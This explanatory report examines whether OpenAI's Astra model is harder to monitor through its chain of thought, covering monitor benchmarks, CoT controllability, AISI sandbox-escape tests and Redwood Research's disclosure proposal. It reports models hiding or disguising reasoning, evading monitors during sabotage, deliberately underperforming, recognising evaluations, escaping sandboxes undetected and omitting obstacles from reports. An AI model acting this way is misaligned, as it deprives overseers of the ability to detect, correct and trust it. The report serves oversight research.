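OpenAI's main tests come from *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, 2025). In each, the model under test does a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what it did. For Astra, the monitor was GPT-5.6 Sol. The questions are of three kinds:

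- The experimenters change the task, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to tell whether the change influenced the answer.
- The task has only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires a particular theorem, and the monitor has to identify the steps taken.
- The result has a property that the experimenters can check, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task, and the monitor has to predict it.

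The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, because it clears nothing.

OpenAI varied what the monitor could read and plotted the scores against the length of the text, but did not give a single figure for the decline.

| What the monitor reads | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
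|---|---|
| Written reasoning only | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap when the reasoning is long |
| Actions and replies only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the drop in the first row comes from Astra writing less. It more often produced little or no reasoning, and what it wrote often left out the evidence the monitor needed. At medium effort, where Astra's reasoning is much shorter than Sol's, it scored lower on almost every test.

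OpenAI then compared the two models at equal reasoning lengths. For long reasoning, the gap largely closed in three tests, including one with programming tasks that can't be solved honestly. It remained in two others, where the experimenters' change shifted Astra's answers but Astra gave a justification in its reasoning that seemed unrelated to the change. Wording also made a difference, since on the impossible programming tasks Astra often described a workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol was more likely to write that it was bypassing the rule.

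The better score for actions and replies is partly a real improvement, because in two tests Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. In a third test, Astra scored higher only because it was worse than Sol at hiding a violation that the experimenters had asked for. Reasoning gives monitors much more information than actions do, so these gains don't make up for the loss when a monitor reads everything.

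Before the release, the UK AI Security Institute found that Astra writes in a more compressed style than Sol. Its reasoning is usually understandable but contains more phrases with no clear meaning. Outsiders normally see only summaries of the reasoning, and the institute found that up to 80% of these summaries were missing in long simulated cyberattacks.

### Tests in which Astra had a reason to hide

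OpenAI also told Astra to conceal what it was doing. Astra avoided detection more often than Sol, both during sabotage and when deliberately doing badly on a test. It sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors. A monitor built for the sabotage test, which could read reasoning and actions, caught nearly every attempt. Deliberate underperformance was much harder to catch. In another test, Astra wrote less when told only that a monitor was reading its reasoning.

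*OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) reported that Astra is more likely to intentionally conceal or disguise its reasoning. The tests mostly support the narrower claim that Astra is better at concealing its reasoning when asked to. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) makes the same distinction and adds that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. A worrying exception is the test in which Astra wrote less without being told to hide its reasoning.

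A related measure, CoT controllability, is a model's ability to follow instructions about how it writes its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. In the UK institute's own test, Astra scored 93% and Sol 48%. In both sets of tests, longer reasoning was harder to control.

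Astra still couldn't hide long reasoning when it needed that reasoning to solve a problem. OpenAI selected mathematics problems that take Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, and asked it to work on them secretly during programming tasks. It solved some of them, but a monitor that read everything Astra wrote and looked for unrelated mathematics detected the work every time. If Astra could do that much reasoning between readable tokens, it should have been able to solve at least some of the problems undetected. This is good evidence that Astra still has to write out its reasoning when a problem is hard enough.

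### Did looping cause the decline?

OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes in architecture aren't behind Astra's greater control over its reasoning. It found that this control increased more during reinforcement learning than it had in earlier models, and that Astra's ability to solve problems without writing increased along with it. But OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that separates the causes, such as a comparison with an unlooped model given the same training. If looping improves what a model can do without writing, it could also have increased control indirectly. OpenAI's statement also covers only control, whereas most of the decline in ordinary use came from shorter reasoning.

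Raschka's simpler explanation for the shorter reasoning is that stronger models make fewer mistakes, so they backtrack less and write less. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller relative of Sol, uses 80% more tokens than Sol for similar results, but Raschka doubts that anyone considers Sol much less interpretable for using fewer. Astra doesn't always use fewer tokens than Sol, but it needs fewer to reach the same accuracy.

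This is probably right about the cause but understates the effect. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor. It also found that a smaller model, given more time to reason, can match a larger one's performance while being easier to monitor, though it uses more computation in total. So a larger model can be harder to monitor even without looping, and the difference between Luna and Sol may matter more than Raschka suggests. Shorter reasoning also can't explain the two tests in which Astra did worse even at equal length.

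Looping could shorten the reasoning because the model does more computation before producing each token. One could test this by running the same model with two and four loops and comparing the length of its reasoning at equal accuracy. If other training that improved ability by the same amount shortened the reasoning at least as much, the effect would not be specific to looping.

Training could also make a model harder to monitor, whatever its depth. If a model were penalized for shortcuts that appear in its written reasoning, it could learn to stop mentioning them while still taking them. This probably didn't happen to Astra, since OpenAI says it is fairly confident that no significant pressure of this kind acted directly on Astra's reasoning. Weaker, indirect pressure is harder to rule out. For example, rewarding good final answers and short reasoning could also teach a model to leave things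 out.

### Equal depth and the ease of adding loops

Even if looping contributed to the decline, it may be no worse than adding ordinary layers. A 32-layer stack run twice is as deep as 64 different layers, but it has fewer parameters and so can represent fewer computations. On this view, doubling a model's depth with new layers deserves as much scrutiny as doubling it with a loop, yet developers have added layers for years without comparable protest.

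That argument seems sound for two finished models of equal depth whose loops keep separate caches, but it's less convincing as a prediction of what developers will do next. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research were among those who worried that Astra would start a race towards more recurrent models. Greenblatt also raised the possibility that OpenAI had trained Astra to use many loops and was limiting the number for now, which would let the company raise it quickly if a competitor pulled ahead.

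Adding distinct layers makes every training step slower and more expensive. With loops, a developer can do most of the training at a low loop count and raise it later, perhaps with a little further training. Huginn's users can already change its loop count. Going from two loops to eight would make the looped part of a model four times as deep without adding any weights.

The extra loops also have to be useful. Kohli and colleagues found that too many made predictions worse, and recent developers have mostly chosen two or three because the gains from more didn't justify the extra compute. But those developers were deciding how to use a limited amount of training compute. A company with a finished model might run many more loops on a few difficult questions, where a better answer is worth the delay. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Astra would benefit from more loops.

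Most of the public criticism also concerned where the method could lead. Several experts told Kahn they were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than about the technique becoming normal at other companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki there was reason for concern even if OpenAI went no further. Steven Adler, another former OpenAI researcher, objected more strongly. Before Pachocki's statement appeared, he wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

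Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank in Washington, called the use of recurrent depth "potentially reckless". In July, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test and attacked the company Hugging Face, and investigators relied on the models' chains of thought to work out what had happened. The incident shows why losing readable reasoning would matter, but not that Astra's loops, if it has them, have already caused such a loss.

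### The trend across developers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since looked at the same problem across several companies. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch a system, so the term covers a model's actions as well as its reasoning.

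According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, Astra solved competition problems that take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing out any steps, while no model that AISI had tested before solved problems of more than about six minutes. This is the finding that fits looping best, because Astra did so much better than the earlier models, but better training or a larger model could produce the same jump. A similar result from a later model known to have no loops would count strongly against looping as the explanation.

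Newer models are also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and has no figures for how often models do it in normal use.

In another experiment, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, and the monitor had access only to their actions. AISI used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Mythos refused to try in 64% of its runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions.

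Shorter written reasoning can't explain this result, because the monitor never read the reasoning. Models have become better at acting without looking suspicious, so part of the general decline in monitorability comes from their greater ability, regardless of architecture.

Evaluation awareness also seems to be increasing. In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. According to 凤凰网, Google acknowledges that Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors. The decline in monitorability therefore isn't limited to OpenAI. But the architectures of Claude and Gemini aren't public either, so comparing companies can't show how much of the decline would have happened without loops.

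AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against behaviour that is hard to disguise or requires long reasoning. It sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

OpenAI's next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was released in November. It is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitors in some tests and shows more signs of recognising evaluations, according to system card passages quoted by the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. It did about as well on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Mowshowitz expects chain-of-thought monitoring to have little value soon in the cases that matter most. The evidence doesn't go that far, since monitors that saw both reasoning and actions could still catch particular sabotage and escape attempts. The quoted passages don't mention a change in depth or loops, so they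 don't help to decide whether recurrence is responsible.

### Redwood's disclosure proposal

A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research proposed a way to settle some of these questions without making companies publish their designs. Under its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), companies would report the opaque serial depth of their models, if necessary as a multiple of an open-weight model's.

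The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes used only internally. They would state the greatest depth of any model in more than trivial use and the depth of those in wide use. An outside evaluator would check the figures. Interviews with employees and a way for them to report false statements could be enough, so the evaluator wouldn't have to see the architecture.

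For Astra, such a report could give outsiders a figure they can interpret, in place of the comparison with GPT-4. It would show whether Astra is much deeper than Sol, and a calculation over a whole answer would count any hidden path from one token to the next. It could also reveal an internal model that runs many more loops, the possibility Greenblatt raised. It would not show how much of its depth a model uses.

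Redwood therefore suggests a second measure, which compares how much a new design improves two things: answers given without written reasoning, and overall ability. If the answers without written reasoning improve unusually fast, the design may be moving reasoning out of the text. This could help distinguish Raschka's explanation from one based on hidden computation, because a generally stronger model should improve both with and without written reasoning.

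Measuring depth also fails to capture some communication between models. Agents that share parts of their KV caches could exchange a lot of information that people can't read while adding little to the longest chain. Redwood wants companies to disclose this sharing separately, along with whether agents store shared memories as vectors.

The proposal also includes direct tests of monitorability about every six months, and whenever a new method greatly increases a leading model's depth. Outside experts would see the full results and run their own experiments. Some tests would train a model to conceal its reasoning, because just asking it to do so might not bring out its full ability. Others would take real misbehaviour from everyday use and check whether it was visible in the model's reasoning.

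Finally, companies would publish a policy stating how they weigh performance against monitorability and what evidence would convince them that a deeper design is safe to use. They would also disclose roughly how much of their research goes into such designs. Redwood accepts that this would reveal some trade secrets but considers the public interest more important.

The proposal doesn't name any company that has agreed to these terms. OpenAI had already made two weaker commitments. Pachocki promised more details about Astra's architecture, and the system card states that OpenAI won't accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" (which the card doesn't specify) without new ways to show that a model's alignment holds up outside training.
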